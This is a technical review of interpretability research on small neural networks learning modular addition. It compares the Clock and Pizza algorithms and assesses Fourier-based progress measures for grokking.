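Even a clear advantage over random frequencies doesn't test the formula itself. A fit with cosines of a + b − c explains only 57% of the variance of the logits in the ordinarily trained networks and 42% in the equalised ones, both below the two-thirds that a network of squaring neurons would reach. Sager and colleagues note that the unexplained parts differ greatly between seeds, with a correlation of only 0.235, and see little evidence of a second computation that the seeds share. The networks clearly rely on a few leading input frequencies, but this isn't evidence that their output follows the formula, and much of it doesn't. A Pizza network also uses waves in its input, so distinguishing it from the Clock requires a more specific change, such as isolating a single circle in the embedding.

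### Replacing what the neurons receive

An experimenter can also replace a neuron's input with a formula and let the network apply its own nonlinearity. If the formula contains only waves in a and waves in b, any products of these waves must come from the neurons.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced the inputs to neurons in GPT-J, a large language model, during ordinary addition. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough for 80% of the prompts when the experimenters set all the others to their averages. The inputs to these neurons were periodic, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing them with fitted trigonometric formulas retained roughly 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs.

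This is a harder test than filtering a neuron's output, because an error in the formula passes through the nonlinearity and can't simply cancel in a weighted sum. It still doesn't show where the multiplication happens, because the inputs also vary with a + b. Earlier layers may already have done the addition before the information reaches many of these neurons.

### Where products first appear

In a one-layer network, examining the neurons' inputs can show which part does the multiplying. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, did this for a diffusion model, which turns noise into images. They represented the numbers modulo 23 by images of the letters A to W and trained a single-layer transformer to produce the letter for a + b from the letters for a and b.

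In the simplest setting, with one fixed image per letter, the attention weights and the content that attention moves both consisted mainly of waves in a alone or b alone, at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. These waves had largely disappeared from the inputs to the neurons, where products of a wave in a and a wave in b dominated. Only a linear map lies between attention and the neurons' inputs, so attention must have formed the products when it multiplied its weights by the content. The neurons' nonlinearity, a smooth relative of ReLU, is applied later and can't have contributed.

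Kim and colleagues then projected the neurons' inputs onto directions associated with the correct output image. The products combined as the addition formulas require, with FVEs between 0.87 and 0.96. As in the mainline network, this match shows that the network represents a + b. Because the projection used the neurons' inputs, it also shows that the representation exists before the neurons process them, which projecting the neurons' outputs could not show.

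The evidence is observational, since they did not replace the products and measure the effect on the generated image. But the same observational measurement would be easy to make in the mainline network, where the analysis of the heads predicts that the neurons' inputs should contain strong products at frequencies 35 and 52 and almost none at 14, 41 and 42. If products appeared at all five frequencies, the account of the attention heads would be wrong, even though every loss reported for the finished network would be the same.

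## Following the measures through training

The earlier checks examined a finished network. Nanda and colleagues also measured restricted and excluded loss at checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, to see whether something builds up gradually before the sudden jump in test accuracy. Restricted loss is computed after keeping only the key frequencies in the logits, and excluded loss after removing them.

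### Hidden progress

The idea comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks on sparse parity. In this task, the input is a row of random signs, and the label depends only on whether the number of minus signs in a few particular positions is even or odd. A partly correct guess at these positions predicts the label no better than chance. In most of their networks, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly.

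Barak and colleagues show mathematically that the gradient is slightly biased towards the relevant positions from the start, so training amplifies them steadily while the error hardly changes. Their experiments are evidence against the alternative explanation, that training searches at random until it finds the right positions. A random search should sometimes finish almost immediately, but they saw no such runs among a million. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples also took similar amounts of time.

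Nanda and colleagues took up the idea of progress measures, which should change before an abrupt improvement, change more smoothly than it does, and be causally linked to it. They derived their measures from the algorithm they had found in the trained network, whereas Barak and colleagues had started from a theory of training.

### What they computed at each checkpoint

Besides the restricted loss (in the version that keeps 20 products and a constant) and the excluded loss, they tracked two properties of the weights:

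- The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, shows how unevenly W_E and W_L spread their weight over the frequencies. It is 0 if all 56 frequencies have the same norm and about 0.91 if five frequencies share everything equally (calculated for this reference).
- The sum of squared weights tracks the overall size of the weights, which weight decay reduces.

### The mainline run

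Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases, followed by a stable period that lasts until epoch 40,000.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Stays high | Stays flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls with the training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Continues to fall |
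| Gini coefficients | Roughly flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | Not described | Falls | Falls sharply |

On this interpretation, the network first memorises its training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it gradually switches to the Fourier algorithm on those pairs, but the memorised solution is still present and causes errors on unseen pairs. Weight decay eventually removes the memorised solution because the algorithm needs smaller weights, and the test loss drops. The sudden improvement would then come after the network has learned the algorithm.

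The excluded loss is the best evidence for this account. The training loss is flat during circuit formation, so the network fits the training pairs about equally well throughout. At epoch 1,400 it can do so without the key frequencies, but by epoch 9,400 it cannot. A network that was slowly building a dense table would not show this change, because removing five of its 56 frequencies would have little effect on its performance.

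The timing is harder to judge. Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking, but they only plot the losses, and give neither values at the phase boundaries nor a numerical rule for placing those boundaries. They also report an inflection point in the restricted loss when grokking begins. A reproduction should therefore report how much of the fall in restricted loss happens before the test loss drops.

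### Other seeds and a second layer

The four networks that differ only in their random starting point have similar curves for restricted loss and the Gini coefficients. All five runs finish memorising by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happen at different times. Nanda and colleagues don't plot the excluded loss for these four networks, so the most informative measure has been replicated less than the other two.

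They do plot it for one two-layer network, where it rises relatively smoothly before grokking. Training is less regular in these networks because of slingshots, sudden disturbances that can occur with optimisers such as AdamW. Many of the one-layer networks grok without slingshots, so slingshots aren't necessary for grokking.

High sparsity isn't necessary for generalisation either. The networks trained with dropout answer more than 99% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the Gini coefficient of their W_E ends at only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 in the one-layer networks trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs. The sharp rise in sparsity during cleanup is therefore a feature of networks trained with weight decay and can't be used as a sign of generalisation in all networks.

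### Frequencies chosen in hindsight

Nanda and colleagues identify the five key frequencies in the finished network, then apply them to its earlier checkpoints. This choice largely determines where the restricted-loss curve starts and ends. The loss starts high because an untrained network can't add with any five frequencies, and it ends low because the finished network uses these five. The restricted loss must therefore fall at some point, so the evidence is in when it falls and how smoothly.

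Choosing the frequencies afterwards also makes the measures unsuitable for prediction, since nobody at epoch 5,000 would know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will happen.

The variant that takes the largest excluded loss over all 56 frequencies can be computed without knowledge of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues don't show its curves, and its values cover a much smaller range. In Balcells's measurements of the finished mainline network, removing the single most damaging frequency gives a loss of 0.024, whereas removing all five key frequencies reduces performance to chance. The rise would be easy to see on a logarithmic scale but nearly invisible on a linear one.

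A validator could also choose the five strongest frequencies in W_L at each checkpoint. If these frequencies changed often before epoch 9,400, it would be misleading to say that one circuit grew steadily throughout that period.

### What a filter can gain on its own

The restricted loss could also fall early for a reason unrelated to the Fourier algorithm. Suppose that on each unseen pair the correct answer's logit is 6 higher than the others on average, but memorisation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every logit. The network would get only about three in ten of these pairs right, because one of the 112 wrong answers would usually come out on top. Averaging the logits over 55 pairs with the same sum would reduce the noise to 0.4 and make almost every answer correct. It wouldn't matter whether the lead of 6 came from waves or from a lookup table. (The calculations under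 this heading were made for this reference.)

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* provides evidence of such an effect in a one-block transformer similar to the mainline network, with P = 113 and 20% of the pairs used for training. Keeping only eight frequencies, chosen from the training data alone, in the network's logits made accuracy on unseen pairs rise roughly 700 updates earlier. The paper attributes this lead to the removal of memorised terms, not to any added signal. So a restricted measure can improve before the network's own accuracy does, even when the frequencies are chosen without hindsight, but part of that lead comes from the filter.

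A second problem is that the Fourier transform mixes the training pairs with the unseen ones, which is why the memorising network described earlier answers every pair correctly once only the five key frequencies are kept. With stored logits of 20, its restricted loss is still about 4.2, and the logits would have to be around 200 to bring that loss down to 1. Memorisation alone can therefore explain high restricted accuracy, but a large fall in restricted loss is hard to explain that way. This weakens Nanda and colleagues' use of their restricted accuracy plot as evidence that the network can generalise before it removes the noise.

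Comparing the five frequencies with all functions of a + b would separate these effects, but the obvious method, averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum, has the same flaw. In the memorising network, averaging puts the correct answer's logit 6 above every other logit for every pair, with a loss of about 0.25, even though the network has learned nothing about unseen pairs.

The average should therefore include only unseen pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) is also unseen, because a network that has memorized the answer for (b, a) may also use it for (a, b). With 30% of the pairs used for training, about 55 such pairs remain for each sum. Averaging over them gives one table of logits, with a row for each sum and a column for each candidate. A validator can then compute three separate losses, one from the whole table, one from only the five key frequencies, and one from only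 five random frequencies among the other 51.

| What the network contains | All functions of a + b | Five key frequencies | Five random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five waves, as in the formula | Low | Low | About 4.73 |
| Dense table with a logit of 20 | 2.3 · 10⁻⁷ | About 3.1 | About 3 |
| Stored training pairs only | About 4.73 | About 4.73 | About 4.73 |

Repeating the comparison at every checkpoint would show when the results for the key frequencies diverge from those for the random ones. If the loss from all functions of a + b fell long before that, the network would contain usable information about the sum before it concentrated on a few frequencies. Circuit formation would then involve two changes, which the restricted loss alone can't distinguish.

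### Training without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues also trained the network without weight decay. In the run they plot, which they call typical, the test loss never drops and the excluded loss never rises. They take this as a sign that the network doesn't form the circuit at all.

The run is a negative control. Training continued after the network had fitted its data, but the network didn't grok and the excluded loss didn't rise, as one would expect of a progress measure. Continued training alone therefore doesn't make the excluded loss rise.

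It is weaker evidence that no circuit forms, because the excluded loss measures how well the network performs without certain components, not how large those components are. Suppose the memorised solution alone gives the correct answer a logit lead of 20 over every other answer on each training pair. The excluded loss would then be about 2.3 · 10⁻⁷ (calculated for this reference), even if strong waves at the key frequencies had also formed. Without weight decay, the network need not lose its memorised solution, so a circuit could grow without affecting the measure. The restricted loss would be more informative here, but Nanda and colleagues don't show it for this run.

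The choice of frequencies is also a problem. A network that never generalises has no key frequencies at the end of training, and Nanda and colleagues don't say which frequencies they removed. If they used the mainline network's five, they would have missed a circuit at other frequencies. Taking the largest value over all 56 frequencies would avoid this.

Grokking doesn't require weight decay. In the paper's other runs, dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5 also led to grokking in all three seeds, while a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. The published times for different strengths of weight decay need checking. The text and the caption of the corresponding plot both state that weaker decay delays grokking, but the text lists times of about 3,000 epochs for a strength of 0.3 and 20,000 for a strength of 3. The two times may have been swapped.

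*Probability-Signature Dynamics* compares four strengths of weight decay in a two-layer network trained on 80% of the pairs, with random labels for a tenth of the training data.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Generalises well |
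| 0.001 | Doesn't converge | Doesn't converge | Doesn't converge |

The first row agrees with the negative control. The second row complicates the account of cleanup, because this network generalises almost perfectly while keeping its random labels memorised. A network can therefore reach good test accuracy without removing every memorised answer. The mainline network may still need to remove them, since it has no wrong labels to memorise and trains on far fewer pairs.

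### Measures that need no chosen frequencies

During training, He et al. track the strongest wave in each neuron's input and output weights, without choosing frequencies for the whole network. They check whether the phase of the output wave is twice that of the input wave, as it is in their finished networks. A second measure, the inverse participation ratio, is the sum of the fourth powers of a neuron's Fourier coefficients divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, and 1/n if n coefficients are equal in size and the rest are zero.

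They trained on 75% of the pairs with P = 23 and also found a memorisation phase, followed by two stages of generalisation. In the first stage, the test loss drops sharply and the neurons become sparser in frequency, but the weights are still growing. Weight decay dominates only after about 10,000 steps. In the mainline network, by contrast, the sum of squared weights is already falling before the test loss drops, so a shrinking norm isn't a reliable sign that generalisation is near.

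He and colleagues also report that the memorising network is right on the mirror images of its training pairs. The network adds the vectors for a and b before doing anything else, so it gives (a, b) and its mirror image (b, a) identical logits. Mirror images of training pairs make up about 72% of the unseen pairs (calculated for this reference), so test accuracy can be high before the network has learned to add.

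*Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, from October 2026, uses all functions of a + b at once. Its Fourier fraction is the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' activations that remains after averaging over input pairs (a, b) with the same sum. A random pattern of activations would have a Fourier fraction of 1/(P + 1) on average, or about 0.03 for P = 31.

The main experiment trained 20 networks with P = 31 and one layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Before the runs began, the experimenters chose to analyse updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that period, every network got all its training pairs right, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to between 0.115 and 0.116.

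The experimenters also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks needed between 9,631 and 11,665 updates. The hidden neurons therefore supported addition well before the network's own output layer made full use of them. This is better evidence of hidden progress than a filter on the logits, because the fit uses neither the labels nor the activations of unseen pairs.

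By the end of training, the Fourier fraction appears to have risen to the level expected of neurons that each respond to a single frequency. The idealised neuron discussed earlier, which receives cos u + cos v, scores 0.114, and one that receives square waves scores 0.111 (both calculated for this reference).

But functions of a − b explain an equally large share of the same neurons' variation, so the rise doesn't show that the neurons have specialised in addition. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* defines a matching control for functions of a − b, and both curves belong in the same plot. If they rise together, the network is forming waves in general, and the output layer has to select the sum.

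In the transformer with P = 113, the experimenters measured the fraction just before the final matrix, after the neurons' contributions had been added together. The fraction rose by 0.78 to 0.83 there. Such a large rise means the unwanted waves have mostly cancelled by this point, which makes it a more specific sign of a + b.

### Structure before grokking, and without it

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, from March 2026, looks for the algorithm in the weights at saturation, when a network first answers 99% of its training pairs correctly. The networks have 256 ReLU neurons and learn addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs, some with wrong labels. For each neuron, the procedure keeps only the frequency and phase of the strongest wave. It then builds an idealised network with square waves as input weights, cosines as output weights and equal amplitudes. The table gives mean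 accuracies on unseen pairs over 15 seeds.

| Wrong labels | Real network at saturation | Idealised from saturation | Real network at the end | Idealised from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

Applying the procedure to random weights gives an accuracy of about 1 in 97, the same as guessing, so the idealisation alone does not produce correct answers. The phases of the waves must contain information about addition by the time the network has memorised its data. This is earlier than one might expect from the mainline run, where the restricted loss was still high at the end of memorisation.

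However, the idealisation makes that information much easier to use. When the procedure also keeps the learned amplitudes and biases, accuracy at saturation falls from 67–86% to 37–63%. Part of the result therefore comes from making all the waves equally strong, which the real network has not yet done. A network trained on entirely random labels would be a useful further control, because random weights can't show what memorisation alone does to the phases.

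The rows with wrong labels matter most for judging progress measures. With 30% wrong labels, the phases contain a nearly complete solution at the end of training, but the network still doesn't generalise. Someone tracking only the idealised accuracy would see it rise from 67.6% to 95.8% and might expect grokking to follow.

The procedure can also give a low score to a network that performs well. For networks that used tanh instead of ReLU, it gave an accuracy of only 0.8%, although the real networks reached 99.6%, because their phases follow a slightly different rule. A low score can therefore mean that the measure assumes the wrong form of the algorithm. The restricted loss has the same weakness.

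### Coming earlier and causing

A progress measure needs a causal link to the improvement, and the curves alone can't establish one. All the measures change while the same optimiser updates the same weights, so two of them can change in sequence even if neither affects the other.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* gives an example in which the Fourier fraction and accuracy on unseen pairs rise together for largely different reasons. In the simplified training run behind one of its proofs, one group of neurons has no connection to the output and so affects no answer, while another produces harmful logits on unseen pairs. Both groups shrink as training continues. The Fourier fraction rises largely because the unconnected neurons shrink, whereas accuracy on unseen pairs rises because the harmful ones do.

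The excluded loss is less open to this objection, since the components it removes do affect the logits. Removing them at a given checkpoint worsens the answers on the training pairs, which shows that the network depends on them at that point, but not that their growth over the previous thousands of epochs caused the later drop in test loss. The run without weight decay doesn't settle this either, because removing weight decay changes the size of all the weights and what happens to the memorised solution, as well as the circuit.

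A more direct experiment would be to remove the key frequencies from W_E and W_L at epoch 5,000 and let training continue. In a control run, the validator would remove an equally large part of the same matrices at other frequencies. If the growth of the key frequencies causes grokking, grokking should come later in the first run than in the control, or happen at a new set of frequencies. If both runs grok at the same time as the original run, the slow growth of those five frequencies did not determine when the network generalised.

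## Telling apart two ways of computing the same formula

The fourth claim is that the network multiplies. The most serious alternative is the Pizza algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, which most of the checks so far can't detect.

### Averaging the points

Let u and v be the angles w_k a and w_k b. Like the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm first places a and b on the circle. It then takes three steps.

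**Average the two points.** Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos((u−v)/2) · (cos((u+v)/2), sin((u+v)/2)).

This step needs only addition. The midpoint's direction gives half the summed angle, and its distance from the centre is |cos((u−v)/2)|. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, some on each side of it. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name comes from.

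**Double the angle.** Doubling turns the half-angle into u + v and also makes opposite points coincide, because twice a half-turn is a full turn. Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos((u−v)/2)| cos(u+v).

The same operation with the axes rotated by 45 degrees gives the sine. A ReLU network can form an absolute value from two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

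**Read off the answer.** The last step is the same as in the Clock and gives

logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b−c)), summed over the key frequencies.

Take 60 + 70 with k = 14 again. The two points, at 156.1 and 242.1 degrees, have their midpoint at (−0.691, −0.239), in the direction of 199.1 degrees. Twice that is 38.2 degrees after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of the correct answer, 17. The absolute values give 0.452 and 0.339 for the two coordinates, which corresponds to an angle of 36.9 degrees. That is slightly off, but still closer to 17 than to the next candidate, 25, at 35.0 degrees. (The example was worked out for this reference.)

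Trained networks use more neurons and get a smoother result. Zhong and colleagues read the weights of a network without attention and found 44 neurons associated with its first circle. For midpoints at a fixed distance from the centre, the combined output of these neurons closely follows a cosine of twice the midpoint's angle.

The algorithm is weakest when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. If they were exactly opposite, their midpoint would be the centre, which has no direction. An odd modulus rules this out, but for nearly opposite pairs the factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| is close to zero, and so the correct answer's lead over other answers is also close to zero. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

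### An ideal Pizza network on the earlier checks

The results under this heading come from calculations for this reference.

If a network follows the Pizza formula exactly, the best Clock fit replaces the factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| with its mean, 2/π, because a − b varies independently of a + b − c. The mean square of the factor is 1/2, so the fit explains (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 81% of the variance, regardless of the number of frequencies.

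As noted earlier, a Pizza network also passes the test of keeping only the waves in a + b. Removing those waves from a network with one frequency leaves

(|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| − 2/π) · cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

The correct answer still has the highest score for the roughly 56% of pairs where the bracket is positive, but it has the lowest score for the other 44%. With a weight of 100 on the cosine, the loss would be about 29, far above the chance level of 4.73, even though the network would still get more than half its answers right.

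| Check | Ideal Clock | Ideal Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Clock formula fitted to the logits | FVE 100% | FVE 81% |
| Only waves in a + b kept | Logits unchanged | All answers correct, weights × 0.64 |
| Waves in a + b removed, one frequency | All candidates tied, loss 4.73 | 56% correct, loss usually far above 4.73 |

The last row gives another reason to report accuracy as well as loss. With four frequencies, all four brackets would be positive for about 10% of pairs if they varied independently, and the correct answer would then always have the highest logit. Guessing is right for 0.9% of pairs. An accuracy of 10% or more after the removal, which is easy to compute, would therefore suggest that the logits depend on a − b. The published removal losses of 6.5 to 11 can't show this.

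### Two measures for whole networks

Zhong and colleagues used P = 59 and trained on 80% of the pairs. Their networks are one-layer transformers with the same width and number of heads as the mainline network, but their input has no equals sign. They compared a network with standard attention to one with constant attention, which always gives a and b the same weight.

Their first measure is gradient symmetricity. For a triple (a, b, c), they compute how the logit for c changes with small changes to the embedding of a, and likewise for b. This gives two vectors, called gradients. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between them, averaged over 100 random triples. The Pizza logits depend only on the average of the two embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and the score is 100%.

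For an ideal Clock with one frequency, the cosine of that angle is cos(w_k(a−b)), which averages zero (calculated for this reference). The network with constant attention scored 99.37%, and the one with standard attention scored 33.36%. The second score is well below the Pizza's but well above an ideal Clock's, which a sample of 100 triples would typically move by only about seven percentage points.

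The 99.37% is weaker evidence than it looks. With constant attention, the neurons receive the sum of the two embeddings, except that a skip connection adds the embedding of b once more. The gradients are therefore nearly equal whatever the neurons compute, even if they produce perfect Clock logits from the sum. So a high score in such a network isn't evidence for the Pizza, although a low score would be evidence against it.

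The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the correct answer for each pair:

q = (standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

In an ideal Pizza network, the difference a − b determines the correct answer's logit, so q is 0. The network with constant attention had a q of 0.17, and the one with standard attention had a q of 0.85. If the correct logits vary by a similar amount at every value of a − b, then a − b accounts for about 97% of their variance in the first network and about 28% in the second.

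For an ideal Clock, q is undefined, because all the correct logits are equal and the formula divides zero by zero. In a trained network that resembles the Clock, q therefore reflects only the small variation that remains. Purely random variation would give a q of about 0.99 for P = 59, and variation that depends only on a + b would give exactly 1 (both calculated for this reference). So a high q means that the logits depend little on a − b, which could also be true of a lookup table.

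The cutoff is not settled either. Zhong and colleagues describe 0 to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical of the Clock, but divide the two at 0.6 when they map where each algorithm occurs.

Measuring distance irrelevance or the fit of either formula requires only the logits. Measuring gradient symmetricity also requires access to the embeddings, but it doesn't alter the network's computation.

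### Isolating one circle

Zhong and colleagues also changed the network itself, replacing the embedding matrix with a version that keeps only two of its principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Each pair of components kept this way contains one circle. This change comes before the neurons, so the linearity argument that weakened many of the earlier replacements doesn't apply.

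In the network with constant attention, accuracy with only one circle fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza's known weakness. In the network with standard attention, accuracy did not depend on a − b, but the logits for the correct answer varied with a + b, which neither formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the final step of the Clock works imperfectly when only one circle is available.

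They then compared both formulas with all 59³ logits of the network with constant attention, one circle at a time.

| Frequency of the circle | FVE of the Clock formula | FVE of the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Clock figures are a little below the 81% of an ideal Pizza network. Part of the gap comes from the method, which scales the logits and the formula to the same variance before comparing them and would give 80% even for an ideal network. The rest suggests that the real network depends on a − b slightly more strongly than the Pizza formula does.

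In the network with constant attention, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles together gave 91.4%. In the network with standard attention, three circles gave 100%. Zhong and colleagues also report 99.7% for the three circles in the constant-attention network, but that figure seems to come instead from removing three other circles and leaving the rest of the embedding in place.

Those further circles have twice the frequencies of the first three, and Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the angles brings nearly opposite points on a circle close together, so each accompanying circle works best where the original circle fails. The accompanying circles reach only 16.7% accuracy by themselves. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these circles matter little in the finished network, but accuracy is a crude measure of their contribution because it doesn't measure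 how far the correct answer's score is above the others.

### Where each algorithm appears

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed standard and constant attention in varying proportions. The attention rate is the share of standard attention, so 1 means an ordinary transformer and 0 means constant attention. At a width of 128, the learned algorithm changed clearly from Pizza to Clock as the rate rose. In wider networks, the change came at a higher rate. They attribute this to the linear layers, whose capacity grows with width, while each head still contributes only one mixing proportion per position.

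The labels are worth checking when comparing papers, because *Modular addition without black-boxes* reverses the attention rates given by Zhong and colleagues, and one sentence in Zhong and colleagues' paper swaps the names of the two example networks.

The mainline network has standard attention and a width of 128, which puts it on the Clock side of this map, but standard attention doesn't guarantee the Clock. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained a network with full attention and a width of 1,024 that was a Pizza by both measures, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. The change between the two algorithms is also gradual. Zhong and colleagues suggest that one network can use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, in which case a single score for the whole network would hide the mixture.

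The algorithm can also change during training. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports that a network with full attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on, which gradually disappeared. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss couldn't detect such a change, because its filter keeps the output of both algorithms.

Zhong and colleagues' map includes only networks with circular embeddings, meaning that the first four principal components are almost pure waves, with an average score of at least 99.5%. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy met this condition. Among networks with two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. Some of the others had embeddings shaped like a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what these networks compute.

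An embedding that consists of a few waves can still fail the test if two frequencies are about equally strong, because a principal component can mix them. Some of the two-thirds of one-layer networks that fail may therefore have embeddings made of waves. A Fourier transform of the embedding, which Nanda and colleagues used, would separate these networks from those with no dominant frequencies.

### Pizza networks with Clock-like logits

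A network can start from the average of two points and still produce logits that look like the Clock's. *Modular addition without black-boxes* shows this for a transformer with P = 59 and constant attention, which cannot multiply a and b before the neurons. The Clock formula explains 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula explains 86%, although one would expect the Pizza formula to fit better.

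The explanation begins by splitting each neuron into two halves:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

If only the absolute-value half contributes to the logits, the result reverses, with the Pizza formula explaining 99% and the Clock formula 85%. The neurons carry out the Pizza's doubling step, but something else then makes the logits resemble the Clock's.

Each neuron's input also contains a second, weaker wave, usually at twice the neuron's main frequency. In this network, neurons tuned to frequency 12 also respond to 24, and those tuned to 22 also respond to 44, which is equivalent to 15 when P = 59. The same doubling occurs in about 84% of neurons in networks trained from other random starting points.

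The linear half x/2 can't multiply anything. It can only add a wave in a to a wave in b. But with doubled frequencies, that sum already has a useful form. If γ is the angle of candidate c, then

cos(2u − γ) + cos(2v − γ) = 2 cos(u−v) cos(u+v−γ).

The Pizza algorithm is weak for opposite points, where cos(u−v) is −1, so this term adds to the correct answer's score there if its weight is negative. Zhong and colleagues had derived the same term for their accompanying circles, where it explained more than 97% of the variance in the isolated logits.

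The size of the correction follows from simple algebra, worked out here for this reference. With correction weight β, the factor in front of the Clock's cosine becomes

|cos((u−v)/2)| − β cos(u−v).

At β = 0.42, the correction cancels the largest part of the dependence on a − b, and the Clock formula explains 98.9% of the variance. At β = 0.37, with half a percent of unrelated variation, the Clock formula explains 98% and the Pizza formula 86%, as published. The factor at β = 0.37 ranges only from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with almost 0 to 1 in a plain Pizza network.

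The Clock formula fits this network better than it fits the mainline network, where it explains 95%, even though this network can't multiply in its attention. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that a network multiplies in its attention. A threshold of 81% rules out a plain Pizza but not a corrected one.

Distance irrelevance is more sensitive. The correct logits of a corrected Pizza still depend only on a − b, but the correction reduces their variation to about a quarter, so noise has more influence. The amount of noise that gives a plain Pizza a score of 0.17 would give the corrected one about 0.56 (calculated for this reference), which is outside the range that Zhong and colleagues call typical of the Pizza. Their standard-attention network scored 0.85, which such a correction could explain only with considerably more noise.

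### High distance irrelevance in networks without attention

Sager and colleagues used distance irrelevance to test whether different training methods lead to different algorithms. Their networks have no attention, and all of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990, regardless of training method. For P = 31, purely random variation would give about 0.976 (calculated for this reference), so these networks show no sign of the Pizza's dependence on a − b.

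They also tested the fits on artificial logits. The Clock formula explained 81% of the variance of exact Pizza logits, and the Pizza formula explained 81% of the variance of exact Clock logits, as the calculation above predicts. They point out that explained variance alone can't distinguish the two formulas, so they fit the Clock terms first and then added the Pizza terms. This raised the fraction of variance explained by 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits, but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks, about as much as for noise.

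Both tests are convincing evidence against the plain Pizza in these networks, but not for the Clock, whose formula explains only 42% to 90% of the variance, depending on the training method. They also provide little evidence about transformers, because Sager and colleagues feed a and b into separate sets of weights, and Zhong and colleagues had already found very high distance irrelevance in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. Those side-by-side networks were also less likely to have circular embeddings, so they and the networks Sager and colleagues tested may use a third kind of algorithm.

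### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* rejects the choice between Clock and Pizza and treats them as two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. In its account, a ReLU neuron that receives a wave is active only where the wave is positive, which is a stretch of neighbouring points on the circle. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer down to a stretch of candidates, and the stretches for several frequencies overlap most at the correct answer.

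The supporting evidence is that, in the first layer of both kinds of transformer, a simple sum of one wave in a and one wave in b fits most of the neurons' inputs well. Products of waves appear in later layers and in the logits. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) contrasts this with the work of Nanda and colleagues, who fitted neurons with polynomials of degree 2. The contrast is smaller than it appears, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, and a ReLU that receives a sum of two waves produces an output that contains their products.

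The unification is plausible at this level of description, but it doesn't help test whether a network multiplies, because any network whose neurons each respond to one wave fits the plan.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger, testable claim that the two kinds of network also work the same way at the lower level, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They took a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, and collected the inputs to all neurons that share a frequency. These inputs would trace a circle, with one point for each value of a + b, if attention had already added the angles, and would fill a disc if it had only added the embeddings.

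In both networks they filled a disc, and two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, four components each explained about a quarter of the variance.

Their theorem is less decisive than this measurement. It proves that the Clock's circle can't occur if each neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b. That assumption already excludes products formed by attention, so the conclusion depends on how well the assumption fits a given network.

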